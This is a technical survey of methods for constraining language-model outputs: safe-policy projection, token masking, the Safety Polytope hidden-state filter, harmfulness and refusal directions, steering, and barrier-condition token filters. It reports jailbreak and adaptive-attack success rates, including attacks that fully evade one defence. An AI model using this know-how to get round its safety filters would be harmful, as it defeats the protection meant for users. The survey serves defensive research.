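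With finitely many states and actions, suitable features always exist, since each state-action pair can have its own feature. For text, that means one feature for every pair of prefix and next token, which brings back the original problem of size. Discounting also gives later harm less weight. If each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, harm at the 500th token has less than 1% of the weight of harm at the first.

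Even with good features, the polyhedron describes averages over all the texts a policy produces. A policy inside it may sometimes produce a harmful text, or one whose own features lie outside the polyhedron. If costs are linear in the features, a flat boundary can also separate harmful texts from harmless ones, but that follows from linearity, not from the argument about mixtures. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* moves from feature averages to the hidden states of single texts, and supports this step with separate evidence that models represent concepts as directions.

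### Correcting one token at a time

Many systems correct a text while the model writes it. At each step, a program sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero and rescales the rest. This operation, called masking, differs from projecting the distribution over whole texts.

Suppose a model's first token is *a* or *b* with equal probability, and its continuation is safe with probability 0.1 after *a* and 0.9 after *b*. Both tokens have some safe ending, so a mask that removes only unsafe endings leaves them at 50:50. But the model produces a safe text beginning with *a* with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and one beginning with *b* with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Conditioning on the text being safe therefore changes the ratio of *a* to *b* to 10:90.

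In general, the correct probability of the next token y is proportional to

p(y)·Φ(y),

where Φ(y) is the probability that the model, continuing freely after y, ends with an acceptable text. Masking replaces Φ(y) with 1 whenever an acceptable ending exists. It checks only that the text is still recoverable and ignores how likely the model is to recover. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, prove that masking gives the right probabilities at a step only if Φ is the same for all allowed tokens. If the limit permits some harm, the average of e^(−λh) over the possible continuations takes the place of Φ. In the example, ε = 0.1 gives 18:82.

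With a perfect checker, masking and rejecting whole drafts both produce only safe texts, but they differ in how often they produce each one. With an imperfect checker, they also differ in safety. Suppose the checker misses a tenth of the unsafe endings. After *a*, the endings it allows have probability 0.1 for safe ones and 0.09 for unsafe ones, so 47% of the texts that begin with *a* are unsafe. After *b*, about 1% are. Masking begins half of its texts with *a*, so 24% of its texts are unsafe overall. Rejecting whole drafts with the same checker gives 9%, because it discards more of the drafts that begin with *a*.

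Miyaoka and Inoue's filter also minimises KL divergence separately at each token, so it may not make the smallest possible change to the distribution over whole texts.

### How large the gap is

The measurements come mostly from work on grammars, where a text is acceptable if it follows a formal syntax. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) prompted the model Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1, and about 90% of its outputs did end in 1. They then added a mask that allowed only 00000 or a five-digit string starting with 1. The share ending in 1 fell to 30%, because once the model began with 0, it could only produce 00000. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) work out the case where every digit is equally likely. The grammar allows 17 strings, so 00000 should have probability 1/17, but masking gives it 1/2.

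The size of the gap varies widely. On 14 grammars for small logical formulas, Özgü and colleagues measured KL divergences between 0.006 and 0.522 for masking with the model Mistral-7B. For comparison, the divergence between 10:90 and 50:50 in the example above is 0.37. Nie and colleagues used total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts, which is 0.4 in the example. For the model Qwen3-8B, they measured distances between 0.17 and 0.68 on small sets of valid JSON, a common data format, and up to 0.996 on balanced brackets. Without a mask, that model had about one chance in ten million of writing a valid bracket string.

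Correcting the gap requires an estimate of Φ. Nie and colleagues show that computing it exactly is intractable for general grammars. Park and colleagues instead learn from earlier samples which prefixes tend to lead to dead ends. Over 2,000 samples on one programming task, their method produced a correct program 1,588 times, against 12 for masking. On another task, where it was slow to converge, it produced a correct program 69 times, against 363 for masking. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that such methods can be slow because they have to encounter each forbidden text before they can correct for it, and the number of forbidden texts can grow exponentially with length. This is a serious drawback for safety, since a harmful message can be reworded in very many ways.

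Sequential Monte Carlo decoding develops several drafts side by side. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) applies it to code and other structured text. After each masked step, the program multiplies a draft's weight by the share of the model's probability that the mask kept. Occasionally it copies high-weight drafts and drops low-weight ones. In the example, drafts that begin with "a" end with weight 0.1 and those that begin with "b" end with weight 0.9, which restores the 10:90 ratio when there are enough drafts. The number of drafts needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the masked distribution and the target.

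With ten drafts, this reweighting brought the output distribution closer to the target. But accuracy rose only from 55.9% to 59.7% on database queries and did not change significantly on a planning task. Loula and colleagues conclude that masking may do less damage in these domains than in ordinary prose.

Other methods estimate the future with less computation. Özgü and colleagues trained a small model on information that the masking program already keeps, which cut the average divergence by a factor of four to five and added almost no time. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) used a simpler statistical model to make the estimate. With 16 drafts, accuracy on function calls rose from 69.7% to about 71.5%, while generation took 3 to 10 times as long as without constraints. They also found that ordinary masking sometimes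 failed to produce a valid text. A model can keep opening brackets, each of them allowed, until it runs out of tokens. About 5% of outputs in JSON format broke the constraint in this way, and a mask that accounted for the remaining length eliminated these failures.

A parser can decide exactly whether a text is grammatical, but detecting harm requires a classifier, which makes mistakes. Texts that satisfy a grammar may also be extremely rare, whereas most answers to ordinary prompts are harmless. For those prompts, rejecting whole drafts takes few attempts and gives the exact projection for the classifier's scores. Token-by-token correction is most useful under attack, when harmless drafts are rare, but the gap can also be largest then.

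### Rare disasters and unlucky prompts

A limit of 2% on expected harm allows 20,000 harmful answers in every million. An average also treats many slight harms like a few grave ones. Scoring harms by severity partly addresses this. If a potentially lethal answer scores 1,000 instead of 1, the same limit of 0.02 allows at most one such answer in 50,000. The condition is still linear, so the set is still convex.

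Some engineers prefer to limit tail risk, for example the average harm of the worst tenth of outputs. The set of distributions that meet such a limit is generally not convex, so a mixture of two models that meet it can break it. Suppose the limit is 1. One model always produces a harm of 1, and another produces a harm of 10 in 1% of cases and none otherwise. Both average 1 over their worst tenth. An equal mixture produces a harm of 10 in 0.5% of cases and a harm of 1 in 50%, so its worst tenth averages 1.45. Separate caps on the probability of each level of severity avoid this problem, because each cap is linear in the distribution.

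Averaging over prompts can hide harm too. *Stepwise Alignment* averages the expected cost over a distribution of prompts and uses the same multiplier λ for all of them. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and the original model answers them harmfully 50% and 1% of the time. Projection onto an average limit of 2% reduces these rates to about 4% and 0.04%, so the first prompt still gets harmful answers at twice the limit. A separate limit for each prompt fixes this and keeps the set convex, but each prompt then needs its own multiplier, including prompts that nobody has tested.

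None of these limits guarantees that a particular answer is harmless unless the permitted probability of harm is zero. The model must then never produce a text from the harmful set, and the only difficulty is identifying that set.

### From distributions to network weights

Developers control the probabilities of texts indirectly, by adjusting a network's weights, and the weights that give safe behaviour need not form a convex set. For example, a network with two weights, w₁ and w₂, might give a harmful answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(w₁w₂)). That probability is about 0.01% at weights (3, 3) and (−3, −3), but 50% at their average, (0, 0). Choosing between the first two networks by coin toss would keep the probability at about 0.01%, but the developer would have to run both.

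Convexity still helps to define the target of training. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) uses it to convert a problem with safety limits into one without them. If some policy meets every limit with room to spare, the right multipliers turn the limits into penalties without changing the best achievable result. Finding those multipliers is a convex problem with one variable per limit, regardless of the network's size. Training a network to match the resulting target is not convex, and the network may only approximate it. Khalifa and colleagues therefore measure the remaining divergence between their trained network and the target. The proof that the target meets the harm limit does not cover the trained network, whose harm rate has to be measured separately.

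## The shape of the safe region among a model's hidden states

A filter that judges an answer while the model is writing it needs a region of individual states, not averages. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* defines a flat-faced region among a model's hidden states. Its method, the Safety Polytope (SaP), flags states outside the region and moves them inside as the model writes. Hidden states are vectors, so unlike texts they have midpoints and nearest points. Only experiments can show whether the safe states fill a flat-faced region, and whether moving a state into it leads to safe text.

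### How the Safety Polytope works

To collect examples, the researchers gave a model prompts designed to break its safety training and recorded the hidden state at layer 20 for every token of its answers. They labeled every token in a harmful answer as unsafe and all other tokens as safe. Even an innocent opening such as "Here is a list" was therefore labeled unsafe if the answer turned out to be harmful.

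An encoder then turns each hidden state h into a longer list of features,

z = max(0, Wh + b),

where W is a learned matrix, b is a learned vector, and the maximum replaces every negative coordinate with zero. In Llama2-7B, h has 4,096 coordinates and z has 16,384. Training pushes most features to zero, in the hope that each remaining one stands for a single concept.

The safe region consists of the feature vectors z that satisfy K linear constraints, φₖ·z ≤ ξₖ. Each constraint has a score sₖ = φₖ·z − ξₖ, and a state is safe if none of its scores is positive. Detecting an unsafe state therefore only requires computing these scores.

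Training adjusts the encoder, the directions φₖ and the limits ξₖ together. A safe example has to satisfy every constraint, so it adds

Σ max(0, κ + sₖ)

to the loss, the quantity that training makes small. An unsafe example has to break only one constraint, j, so it adds

max(0, κ − sⱼ).

The margin κ keeps examples away from the boundary. With κ = 1, a safe example with scores −3 and −0.4 adds 0.6 to the loss, because its second score is too close to zero. An unsafe example with scores 2 and −5 adds nothing if j, the constraint assigned to it, is the first one. The program starts by assigning each example to the constraint it breaks most, then reassigns some examples to spread them over more faces. Some faces came to specialise without category labels. One responded mainly to kidnapping and another to bullying, while many hardly ever responded.

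When a new state h₀ breaks a constraint, SaP looks for the nearest state that breaks none:

minimise ‖h − h₀‖₁ subject to sₖ(h) ≤ 0 for every k,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the sizes of the changes to all coordinates. The model computes its remaining layers from the corrected state and picks a token, and the procedure starts again for the next one.

In practice, the program takes 100 gradient steps on a substitute problem, which adds a penalty for broken constraints to the distance. The result is not guaranteed to satisfy the constraints. For Ministral-8B, the penalty is 0.25 per unit of violation. Suppose that one score is positive and that changing the most effective coordinate by one unit lowers it by 3. The move adds 1 to the distance and removes only 0.75 of penalty, so the best solution leaves the state outside. For Qwen2-1.5B, the published formula also includes a reward for every unit by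 which a state lies inside a constraint, 500 times as large as the penalty for a unit of violation. The search then pushes the state deep into the region instead of stopping at the nearest safe point.

The safe region is convex among feature vectors, but because of the encoder it may not be convex among hidden states, where the search takes place. Suppose h is a single number and the encoder outputs two features, max(0, h) and max(0, −h). Requiring these features to add up to at least 1 gives a flat boundary in the space of feature vectors z, but the safe hidden states are those with h ≥ 1 or h ≤ −1. The state h = 0 then has two nearest safe states, 1 and −1.

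### Results under attack

The researchers tested SaP on three open models against nine kinds of attack. Some attacks add a string of characters found by automatic search, some use jailbreak prompts that people wrote, one is the harmful request alone, and an adaptive attack uses a prompt tailored to the model. For each model, the researchers trained the polytope on the three most effective of the eight non-adaptive attacks and tested it on all nine. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

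| Model | Attack success, average of nine | Adaptive attack alone | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.9% → 0.3% | 60% → 2% | 45.8% → 45.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.8% → 3.3% | 100% → 14% | 63.4% → 63.3% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6% → 11.8% | 100% → 100% | 52.7% → 52.7% |

On Qwen2, SaP reduced the average success rate of the other eight attacks to 0.8% but had no effect on the adaptive one. The researchers also tried a version that replaces the next token with "Sorry" whenever a state lies outside the polytope, and the adaptive attack still succeeded 90% of the time. Most of its harmful answers therefore seem to have come from states inside the polytope, which projection leaves unchanged.

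On Ministral, the "Sorry" version stopped the adaptive attack completely, but MMLU accuracy fell from 63.4% to 28.5%, so the learned boundary excluded the hidden states that produce many ordinary answers. SaP's gentler corrections preserved those answers, but under many attacks they made Ministral's text incoherent. An incoherent answer counts as a failed attack, so the attack success rates do not measure how often the model gave a sensible safe reply.

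The researchers also trained an ordinary neural network with about as many parameters on the same labels and used it to correct hidden states in the same way. The network classified held-out states more accurately than the polytope on all three models (97% against 91% on Llama2, for example). But attacks succeeded more often when it made the corrections, on average 5% of the time on Llama2, 41% on Ministral and 16% on Qwen2. The polytope may have guided corrections better because its scores rise steadily with distance from the boundary, while the scores of a network trained to output probabilities can be almost flat there and give the search little direction.

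### From safe averages to safe states

The polyhedron of safe policies concerns averages, so SaP needs another assumption for single hidden states. This is the linear representation hypothesis, that a model represents a concept as a direction among its hidden states. Suppose h is a text's hidden state, w is the direction for violence, and w·h measures how violent the text is. A limit on violence then restricts h to a half-space, and limits on several such concepts restrict it to a polytope.

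A polytope is still not enough, because a state falls outside it by breaking any one limit, while some harms require two conditions at once. Let *a* measure how much a text is about poisons and *b* how much usable instruction it gives, and suppose that a text is harmful only if both exceed 0.5. The safe region is then L-shaped, even though both concepts are linear. The states (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) are safe, but their average, (0.75, 0.75), is not.

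An encoder can fix this by adding max(0, a − b) as a feature. For non-negative values, the smaller of a and b equals a − max(0, a − b), so a single flat constraint on a and the new feature describes the L exactly. Flat faces may therefore reflect the encoder more than the model's own hidden states.

SaP's experiments include a version without the encoder, which places the polytope directly among the hidden states. Average success over seven of the attacks was:

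| Model | No defence | Polytope without encoder | Polytope with encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 7.8% | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 47.9% | 51.5% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 14.7% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

For two of the three models, a polytope (a region with flat faces) among the hidden states gave little or no protection. More careful tuning might have improved the protection, but these results do not support the view that the safe states themselves form a polytope.

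The differences between shapes are smaller in classification. BeaverTails is a collection of 330,000 labelled examples in 14 categories of harm. With all categories pooled, a single flat boundary reached 81.2% accuracy on Llama2's hidden states, a polytope 82.2% and a neural network 83.9%. A single plane thus achieves most of this accuracy, and extra faces and curvature each add a point or two.

### How many directions harmfulness takes up

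In 2024, researchers found that one direction among a model's hidden states can switch refusals on or off. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied refusal in 14 languages. But whether a model refuses a request is different from whether the request is harmful, since a model can refuse a harmless request or accept a harmful one.

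Later work on safety itself appears to disagree about the number of directions. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) report in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* that one is enough. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, fitted 55 directions for different kinds of harm and found that they nearly coincide. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) distinguishes two directions, and *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* (2025) reports no direction that governs only safety.

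| Work | Material | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Ermellino and colleagues | 250 safe and 250 unsafe prompts for each subject area; eight models with up to 3 billion parameters | With Llama 3.2-3B, F1 scores of 0.99 for finance, about 0.8 for social media and 0.74 for subtle hate speech |
| Shah and colleagues | 10 prompts for each of 55 kinds of harm, and 10 harmless prompts; Llama-3.1-8B | One direction holds at least 95% of the total squared length of the 55 in all layers but one |
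| *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* | Harmful and harmless instructions, some accepted and some refused | Moving states along the two directions has different effects |
| *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* | Weights and hidden states of five open models | Subspaces that amplify safe behaviour also amplify unsafe behaviour |

The F1 score accounts for both missed harmful prompts and false alarms, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Ermellino and colleagues fitted a separate direction for every subject area and every language, so the claim of a single direction holds only within one data set. A flat boundary can split 500 points in general position in a space of 1,536 dimensions, the size of Qwen2-1.5B's hidden states, no matter how they are labeled, so only the scores on new prompts count as evidence. Those scores are high for finance and law and lowest for implicit hatred.

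Ermellino and colleagues also tried to show that the direction plays a causal role. They subtracted a multiple of it from the hidden states of unsafe prompts, and their classifier then labelled nearly all of these "safe". But the direction came from that same classifier. If its score is w·h + b, subtracting α units along w lowers the score by α|w|, so a large enough α will flip the label. A random direction has almost no effect on the score because, in many dimensions, it is nearly perpendicular to w. The researchers did not examine what the models then wrote.

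The near-coincidence that Shah and colleagues found may come from their choice of examples. All 55 classifiers compared one kind of harm with harmless prompts from the same other data set. Let m be the average hidden state of all harmful prompts, s that of the harmless ones, and m + eₖ the average for harm k. Each direction is then roughly

(m − s) + eₖ.

If the squared length of m − s is at least 19 times the average squared length of the eₖ, one direction accounts for at least 95% of the total. The shared part m − s contains everything that distinguishes the two data sets, including style. The weapons classifier gave some of its highest scores to the words "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "the".

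Shah and colleagues removed each direction and trained new classifiers, which still separated the prompts with high accuracy, so the information isn't confined to one direction. Pushing hidden states against the dominant direction cut the success of one automated attack from 94% to 50%, so that direction does influence what the model writes.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compares hidden states at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting markers after the instruction. Harmful instructions that the model accepted lay near other harmful ones at the first position, but near accepted harmless ones at the second. To test the harmfulness and refusal directions, the researchers added a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the request could cause harm. Moving the hidden states along the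 harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Moving them along the refusal direction generally left the answer as "No", although the same change makes the model refuse when the question is absent. Refusal directions were fairly similar across categories of harm, while harmfulness directions varied more. *HARC* (2026) also finds two separable directions, reports that jailbreaks suppress them before the answer begins, and trains models to couple them.

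This distinction may explain why so many of Ministral's MMLU answers fell outside the polytope. SaP's safe examples came from attacks that failed, presumably often because the model refused. A boundary trained on them may separate refusing from complying, and answering a multiple-choice question is complying.

The negative result of *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* is compatible with accurate classifiers. Two groups of points might both spread over ten metres from left to right, with one group a centimetre above the other. A flat boundary would separate them perfectly, even though they occupy almost the same space and vary mainly along the same direction. Safe and unsafe prompts can overlap in this sense and still be separable. Moving states is harder than classifying them, because a direction that separates two groups may also carry information that the model needs for other purposes.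 Conversely, *Activation Flow* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that vectors that change a behaviour can be poor at detecting it.

### Fewer planes, and cones

In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) kept SaP's linear constraints but changed the encoder and the constraints' starting positions. They used a sparse autoencoder, whose features must also contain enough information to reconstruct the hidden state. Before training the constraints, they grouped the unsafe examples into clusters and placed one plane in front of each cluster, facing its centre. They trained separate constraints for each of the 14 BeaverTails categories.

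On Qwen3.5-9B, this procedure selected two planes for 12 of the 14 categories, with accuracies of 95 to 99%. With random starting directions on the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, the best number of planes had ranged from 5 to 25. Uehara and colleagues take the low number as suggestive evidence that safety has a simple linear description. But the program selects the number of planes using a score for how well the examples cluster. That score is undefined for a single cluster, so two is the lowest number the program can meaningfully select. On Qwen2-1.5B, using two planes sometimes lowered accuracy. For child abuse, two planes reached 83%, compared with 93% for five planes with random starting directions.

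Uehara and colleagues also replaced the planes with cones. A state counts as unsafe if it lies inside a cone, meaning that the line from the cone's tip to the state makes an angle smaller than α with the cone's axis. At α = 90° the cone is a half-space, and the constraint is the same as in SaP. Below 90° the safe region, which is everything outside the cone, is no longer convex. For a cone in the plane with its tip at the origin, its axis pointing right and α = 50°, the points (1, 2) and (1, −2) are safe, but their midpoint, (1, 0), is unsafe. The midpoint also has two nearest safe points, one on each edge of the cone.

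In a single model for all categories, cones classified 95.6% of examples correctly and planes 94.0%. This is weak evidence for curved boundaries, because Uehara and colleagues attribute the gap to the unequal scales of the planes' constraints, which the cone version evens out. In their most accurate per-category setting, the cones' angles averaged 87°, which is almost flat, although the cones for child abuse and self-harm narrowed to about 50°. Cylinders reached 95.0% in the single model, but 27 of their 36 radii shrank to zero. Cylinders did not improve on planes when each category had separate constraints on Qwen2-1.5B.

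Nearly all these figures come from test examples drawn from the same collection as the training examples, and the experiments include no adaptive attacks or correction of hidden states. In a separate test on 482 prompts with Qwen2-1.5B, adding the polytope raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 82.4% to 84.1% but lowered the share of harmless prompts allowed from 96.5% to 89.3%.

### Separating a sample and enclosing a region

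A polytope can separate a finite sample without error exactly when no unsafe example is a weighted average of safe ones. This condition covers only the examples in the sample, so the polytope may still misclassify new ones. Suppose the safe examples lie around the point (−1, 0) and the unsafe ones around (1, 0). The vertical line through the origin separates them, and everything to its left counts as safe. If a new kind of harmful answer produces states around (−2, 6), the classifier will label them safe. The adaptive attack on Qwen2 may be an example of this.

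Lindner and colleagues used a more conservative region for policies, containing only weighted averages of safe examples. The standard algorithm for computing such a region from N examples in d dimensions takes a number of steps that grows as N^(d/2), which is impractical for thousands of dimensions. SaP therefore fits a classifier, whose region extends in every direction until it reaches a face. Even the smaller region would not guarantee that the hidden states inside it are safe, because later layers may process the average of two safe states quite differently from either one.

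*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* cites a bound on how many examples are enough to learn a polytope. The bound assumes that some polytope perfectly separates safe from unsafe examples, but the fitted polytopes misclassify about 18% of the pooled BeaverTails data.

### Corrected states that no text produces

All the labels belong to hidden states that the model computed from real text. A correction produces a vector that the model did not compute and that may not correspond to any text. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a similar result for steering, which adds a fixed vector to hidden states to change a model's behaviour. A model with a finite vocabulary and a limited context can read only finitely many prompts, so at any layer these prompts produce only finitely many points in a continuous space. Under mild assumptions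 about the network, a steered state has probability zero of coinciding with one of those points. Even if the vector is chosen to hit one of them exactly, the match almost surely fails at the next token.

A difference in the tenth decimal place is enough to rule out an exact match. The theorem does not settle whether some prompt comes close, and it does not cover the rounding of numbers in compressed models. It also applies to fixed vectors, not to SaP's search, although there is no more reason to expect a search that moves a state to the boundary to land exactly on a natural state.

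Mishra and colleagues' experiments suggest that steered hidden states lie a non-negligible distance from natural ones. In three small models, an algorithm that reconstructs prompts from natural hidden states failed on steered ones at the first token. The closest natural states usually belonged to the original prompt, which produces ordinary behaviour. Very different states can also produce the same behaviour. Placing 32 or 64 examples of harmful answers before a request made a Llama model comply, as steering did, but moved its hidden states further from the steered ones.

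*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compared the length of effective steering vectors with the length of the changes that occur naturally when the model performs the target task. In the two settings tested, the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change. Steering at the natural length had little effect.

Artificial hidden states can even have the same mean and correlations as natural ones and still be recognisable as artificial. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, generated random vectors with these statistics. Natural states generally grow longer through the layers, but the artificial ones often shrank. At the best layer of each of three models, ranking states by this change in length alone placed the natural state above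 the artificial one in 96.5 to 99.7% of pairs.

Finlayson and colleagues explain this with basins, regions where the next layers draw nearby states together. Pairs of natural states usually lay in separate basins, with a zone between them where the layers push states apart. As artificial states passed through more layers, they behaved more like natural ones. This self-correction may be why models stay fluent under steering. It could also undo small corrections made by a filter.

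In Llama 3 8B, answers that comply and answers that refuse fell into different basins. Moving only the first hidden state of the answer to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin made the model refuse. In this picture, the safe states form several clusters, separated by states the model doesn't normally produce. A convex region that contains two clusters must also contain the states between them. The nearest point that satisfies SaP's constraints may well be one of these in-between states, because the search limits only how far the state moves.

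The natural states can also lie on a curved surface. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) studies questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Moving a hidden state in a straight line from one answer to another produced outputs far from the model's natural ones, while moving it along a curve fitted to natural states kept the outputs close to natural ones. The theory in *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that strong steering reduces a model's ability because it moves hidden states off such a surface. This assumption is consistent with the incoherent text that SaP produced with Ministral, but excessive corrections within the natural range could have the same effect.

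If basins matter, a filter should move the state inside a natural basin rather than to the nearest permitted point. Finlayson and colleagues tested this idea by switching a model from English to Chinese. When they adjusted the strength of each correction so that the state landed at the bottom of the neighbouring basin, the model produced Chinese tokens 77.9% of the time on text from a new source, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength. They did not repeat the comparison for harmful and harmless answers.

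## Barrier conditions applied to each next token

A filter that chooses among tokens reaches only states that correspond to text the model could have written, whereas a filter that moves hidden states can produce vectors that correspond to no text. *CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024; revised November 2025) was the first paper to base the choice of token on a barrier condition. Its filter uses the discrete-time condition from control theory almost symbol for symbol, so it is a good test of how much of the theory carries over to text.

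### How the filter chooses a token

The filter needs a score h(x) for every text x, negative if the text is undesirable and zero or more otherwise. Miyaoka and Inoue compute theirs using a classifier, trained on Twitter posts, that gives each text a probability of being positive, neutral or negative in tone. The score is the positive probability minus the larger of the other two. A text rated 70% positive, 20% neutral and 10% negative scores 0.5.

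To choose the next token, the program

1. computes the score h(x) of the text so far;
2. goes through the vocabulary from the most probable token to the least, and scores the text x ⊕ t that each token t would produce;
3. keeps the token if h(x ⊕ t) ≥ γ·h(x), where γ is a constant between 0 and 1;
4. stops after finding 30 such tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and picks one of them at random according to these probabilities.

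Suppose that the text so far scores 0.5 and only four tokens can follow. The last three columns give their probabilities after filtering.

| Score after the token | Original probability | γ = 0 | γ = 0.8 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.444 | 0.571 | 1 |
| 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.333 | 0.429 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.222 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Miyaoka and Inoue prove that, of all distributions that give the rejected tokens no probability, the rescaled one has the smallest KL divergence from the model's original distribution. Rescaling is thus the KL projection for a harm limit of zero, applied to a single token. The divergence is −log p(A), where p(A) is the model's total probability for the permitted tokens, and it measures how strongly the filter interferes. In the table it is 0.11 for γ = 0, 0.36 for γ = 0.8 and 0.92 for γ = 1.

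The theorem covers one token at a time, not the distribution over whole texts. It also does not cover the shortcut of stopping at 30 tokens, which drops any permitted tokens further down the list.

### What γ controls

From a score of 0.5 with γ = 0.8, the next score must be at least 0.4 and the one after that at least 0.32. After ten tokens the minimum is 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.054, and after thirty it is about 0.0006. The minimum never becomes negative, so a text that starts out desirable remains so, at least according to the classifier. But Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) object in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* that barrier filters let a formally safe text come arbitrarily close to the threshold, which leaves little room for error.

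These floors are worst cases, because the program recomputes the requirement from the current score at every step. If a token raises the score to 0.9, the next token must keep it at 0.72 or above.

As in control, γ = 0 gives a plain threshold and γ = 1 forbids any fall in the score. The revised paper says that γ = 1 is equivalent to a blocklist, but under its own formula the equivalent value is γ = 0. The error probably came from a change of notation, since the 2024 version used α = 1 − γ and correctly equated a blocklist with α = 1.

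If the text starts out undesirable, the order of strictness reverses. From a score of −0.5, the next score must be at least 0 with γ = 0 and at least −0.4 with γ = 0.8, while with γ = 1 it just must not fall. With γ = 0.8, the minimum rises towards zero with each token but never reaches it, so the filter does not guarantee that an undesirable text becomes desirable.

### An experiment with positive text

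In the revised version, Miyaoka and Inoue tested whether the filter could keep Llama 3 8B's text positive in sentiment, rather than free of harm. They used the first five tokens of 50 Reddit comments, choosing openings that scored positive but whose continuations by the unfiltered model did not. The model then added up to 30 tokens to each opening, and another language model, GPT-5-mini, rated the results.

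| Setting | Positiveness | Naturalness | Rejected tokens per text | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.242 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.114 |
| γ = 0 | 0.368 | 0.358 | 368 | 0.141 |
| γ = 0.2 | 0.356 | 0.333 | 299 | 0.135 |
| γ = 0.4 | 0.363 | 0.364 | 469 | 0.137 |
| γ = 0.6 | 0.350 | 0.347 | 335 | 0.135 |
| γ = 0.8 | 0.385 | 0.327 | 575 | 0.140 |
| γ = 1 | 0.660 | 0.324 | 10,500 | 0.548 |

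Only γ = 1 stands out, with by far the most positive texts. But the program rejected about 350 candidates for every token it wrote and took almost five times as long as without a filter. One text at this setting turned into hashtags such as "#lovely #fun #easter", which presumably score well with a classifier trained on Twitter posts.

Positiveness hardly differs among the other settings and shows no steady trend between γ = 0 and γ = 0.8. The plain threshold raised it by 0.126 and the best intermediate setting by 0.143, but with only 50 prompts, that difference may well be due to chance.

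### What the barrier adds to a threshold

A barrier makes a car slow down early because braking takes time, but the score of a text can change by any amount in a single token. A margin doesn't guarantee any warning, so a text that scores 0.9 may be one word away from −0.8. But the filter scores each candidate before choosing it, so a plain threshold rejects that word as reliably as a barrier does. As long as some permitted token exists at each step, γ = 0 is enough to keep the score from going negative.

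A positive γ also limits how much the score can drop at once. With γ = 0.8, the filter rejects a token that takes the score from 0.9 to 0.6 but accepts one that takes it from 0.5 to 0.4, even though the rejected text has the higher score. Miyaoka and Inoue justify this by saying the filter should also exclude tokens that "give the conversation a dubious tone". A sudden drop may be an early sign of trouble, but this is a hypothesis about language that the barrier theorem does not support or refute.

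The barrier may also lead the model to texts that need less correction later. At any given text with a positive score, the barrier rejects every token that the threshold rejects and possibly more. Yet when Miyaoka and Inoue generated 100 continuations of a single sentence for the 2024 paper, the threshold rejected an average of 210 tokens per text, compared with 138 for γ = 0.2 and 162 for γ = 0.7. In an example they plotted, the score under the threshold often stayed near zero, where a small decline would make a token unacceptable. The later experiment does not confirm the advantage, since two of the four intermediate settings rejected more tokens than the threshold and two rejected fewer. Neither version of the paper tests a fixed margin, such as requiring every score to be at least 0.2, which would keep texts away from zero more directly.

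The larger difference from the car is in the score. Sentiment is measured only on the text so far, so it doesn't show whether the model can still finish the text acceptably. It is like the car's current distance to the wall, rather than the distance that would remain after an emergency stop.

### Sentences that get worse before they get better

Miyaoka and Inoue give the example "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" The whole sentence is encouraging, but the filter may reject "clumsy" because the text is negative at that point. Rejecting the word is a mistake, since only the finished sentence matters for tone. But if a text gives dangerous instructions partway through, that can matter a great deal, because the reader still has them even if a warning follows.

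To allow for such sentences, the revised paper adds a version that looks several tokens ahead. The program samples blocks of H tokens from the model and keeps a block y if h(x ⊕ y) ≥ γ·h(x), ignoring the scores partway through the block. Once it has K acceptable blocks, it picks one at random, in proportion to the model's probability of writing it. Miyaoka and Inoue compared this version, with H = 3 and γ = 0.2, to blockwise best-of-K, an earlier method that samples K blocks and takes the one with the highest score, even if that score is negative.

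| K | Method | Non-positive texts | Naturalness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Barrier | 0% | 0.722 | 0.157 |
| 2 | Best-of-K | 30% | 0.592 | 0.309 |
| 4 | Barrier | 0% | 0.718 | 0.333 |
| 4 | Best-of-K | 2% | 0.695 | 0.655 |
| 5 | Barrier | 0% | 0.727 | 0.419 |
| 5 | Best-of-K | 0% | 0.701 | 1.05 |

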